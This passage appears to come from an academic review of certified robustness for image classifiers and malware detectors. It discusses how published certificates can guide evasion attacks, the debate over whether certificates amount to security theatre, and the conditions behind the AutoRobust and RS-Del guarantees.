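The adversary may also tamper with the training data. The threat model of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues rules this out, but a vendor who retrains on files submitted by the public cannot do so without further checks. Even a sound certificate for the retrained detector guarantees only that flagged files stay flagged, and the tampering may have caused the detector to miss a particular kind of malware from the start.

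### Certificates as a guide for attackers

A certificate tells an attacker where not to look. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, turned this into an attack with two stages:

1. While the classifier still gives the original verdict, the attacker makes each step longer than the certified radius, because no shorter step can change the verdict.
2. Once an altered image evades, its own certificate shows how far the attacker can move back towards the original without losing the evasion. Repeating this makes the change smaller.

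The next table compares this attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows the slope of the classifier's output. The classifiers used randomised smoothing with a noise level of 0.5.

| Images | Success: new attack, PGD | Median size of change: new attack, PGD | Seconds per image: new attack, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 90%, 91% | 2.02, 2.17 | 0.34, 2.04 |
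| CIFAR-10 | 91%, 92% | 0.83, 0.92 | 0.53, 2.17 |
| ImageNet | 63%, 82% | 1.14, 2.05 | 4.49, 51.46 |

On the two smaller datasets, the changes were 7% and 10% smaller and the attack ran four to six times as fast. The reduction on ImageNet was much larger, but this may be because the new attack failed on the difficult images. It succeeded on fewer images, and the medians include only successful attacks. Its highest achievable success rate was slightly below PGD's on the smaller datasets and well below it on ImageNet.

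Cullen and colleagues stress that the attack does not break any certificate. It also cannot lower p, since p already refers to the best possible adversary, who needs no extra information. But publication can bring real attackers closer to that adversary. Smaller changes help an attacker when a person might notice them, as with images. A malware author cares less about the size of the change and would benefit mainly from the faster search.

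If the detector publishes its vote shares, anyone who knows the noise level can recalculate the radius, even when the certificates are withheld. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend releasing only the verdict, although they leave testing this defence to later work. An attacker could still train a substitute model, with more effort. Attackers learn much less from a universal guarantee for a monotone detector, which reveals only that additions never help any flagged file evade detection.

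### The dispute over security theatre

In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide more security theatre than actual security. Security theatre makes people feel safer without making them much safer. The word "guarantee" suggests protection against all manipulation, but the theorem covers only one classifier and one kind of change. Cullen and colleagues note that risk-management standards treat security as something an organisation must monitor continuously. They accept that a small organisation may satisfy its auditors just by recording its certificates, but think that more complicated security systems need a more nuanced approach.

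They go further and claim that the only reliable information a certification method currently gives a user is the absence of a certificate. This is too strong for the guarantees in malware detection. They accept that a verdict stays constant if the attacker is limited to the certified changes. When an evaluator has established that the flagged programs are malicious, a constant verdict is also correct. The claim is more convincing for incoming files of unknown class.

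Cullen and colleagues record the view that partial protection is better than none. They also record the objection that certification is still basic research, that its technical readers can be expected to understand the conditions, and that ease of use can come later. They reply that managers without this background will also base decisions on the results, so researchers should explain the limits now.

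The best argument for certification comes from the history of defences. Researchers proposed a defence against one-step attacks, attackers moved to several steps, and the next defence failed in turn. A correct certificate ends this cycle for the changes it covers, because none of those changes can produce an evasion, whatever search method the attacker uses. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues defend guarantees on similar grounds, as protection against an adversary whose capabilities the analyst has defined in advance. Jin and colleagues found false certificates, as did Voráček and Hein, and both groups responded with methods for producing sound ones.

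The two sides overlap. Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein have published methods for enlarging certified regions, and Rubinstein also co-wrote the work on rounding errors. They disagree with other researchers less about the theorems than about how people will use them, and there is little evidence on that question. Cullen and colleagues point to studies of how people respond to explanations of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about personal data. Similar studies could test whether buyers of certified detectors neglect other protections.

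### The full form of a certified statement

A reader can judge a guarantee only if its conditions are stated with the result. The table lists the conditions for AutoRobust's hardened binary model and for RS-Del at 99.5% deletion.

| Item | AutoRobust | RS-Del |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier version | Binary model after 15 rounds of hardening | MalConv with a majority vote over randomly shortened copies |
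| Population | Virlock, Vobfus and Shipup malware from 2017 to 2020, run offline for 150 seconds and labelled correctly before the attack | Malicious and harmless Windows programs in the Sleipnir2 test set |
| Capability set | Addition of report entries in all 13 categories, replacement in all except system functions, no removal | Deletion, insertion or replacement of any byte |
| Budget | 2,000 changes per report | 128 edits per file |
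| Kind of proof | None; one newly trained agent attacked the model | Randomised smoothing, with a vote estimated from samples |
| Result | 1.6% of attacks succeeded, so p is at most about 0.984 | 91% of files classified correctly with a certificate |
| Confidence | Unknown without the number of programs attacked | 95% for each file, for the exact vote |
| False-alarm rate | Between 0 and about 2.7%, inferred from accuracy | 0.5% |

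AutoRobust's result comes from an attack, which gives only an upper limit on p, so quoting it as "98.4% robust" would be wrong. RS-Del's 91% comes from a proof, but it is not a value of p either, because it counts harmless files as well as malicious ones. To get a lower bound on p, an evaluator would have to count the certificates among flagged malware only.

Some of the missing entries would take almost no work to supply. If AutoRobust's final agent had attacked 1,000 independent programs and 16 had evaded detection (1.6%), the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would be about 0.9% to 2.6%. With 2 evasions in 125 programs, the observed rate would be the same, but the interval would extend above 5%.
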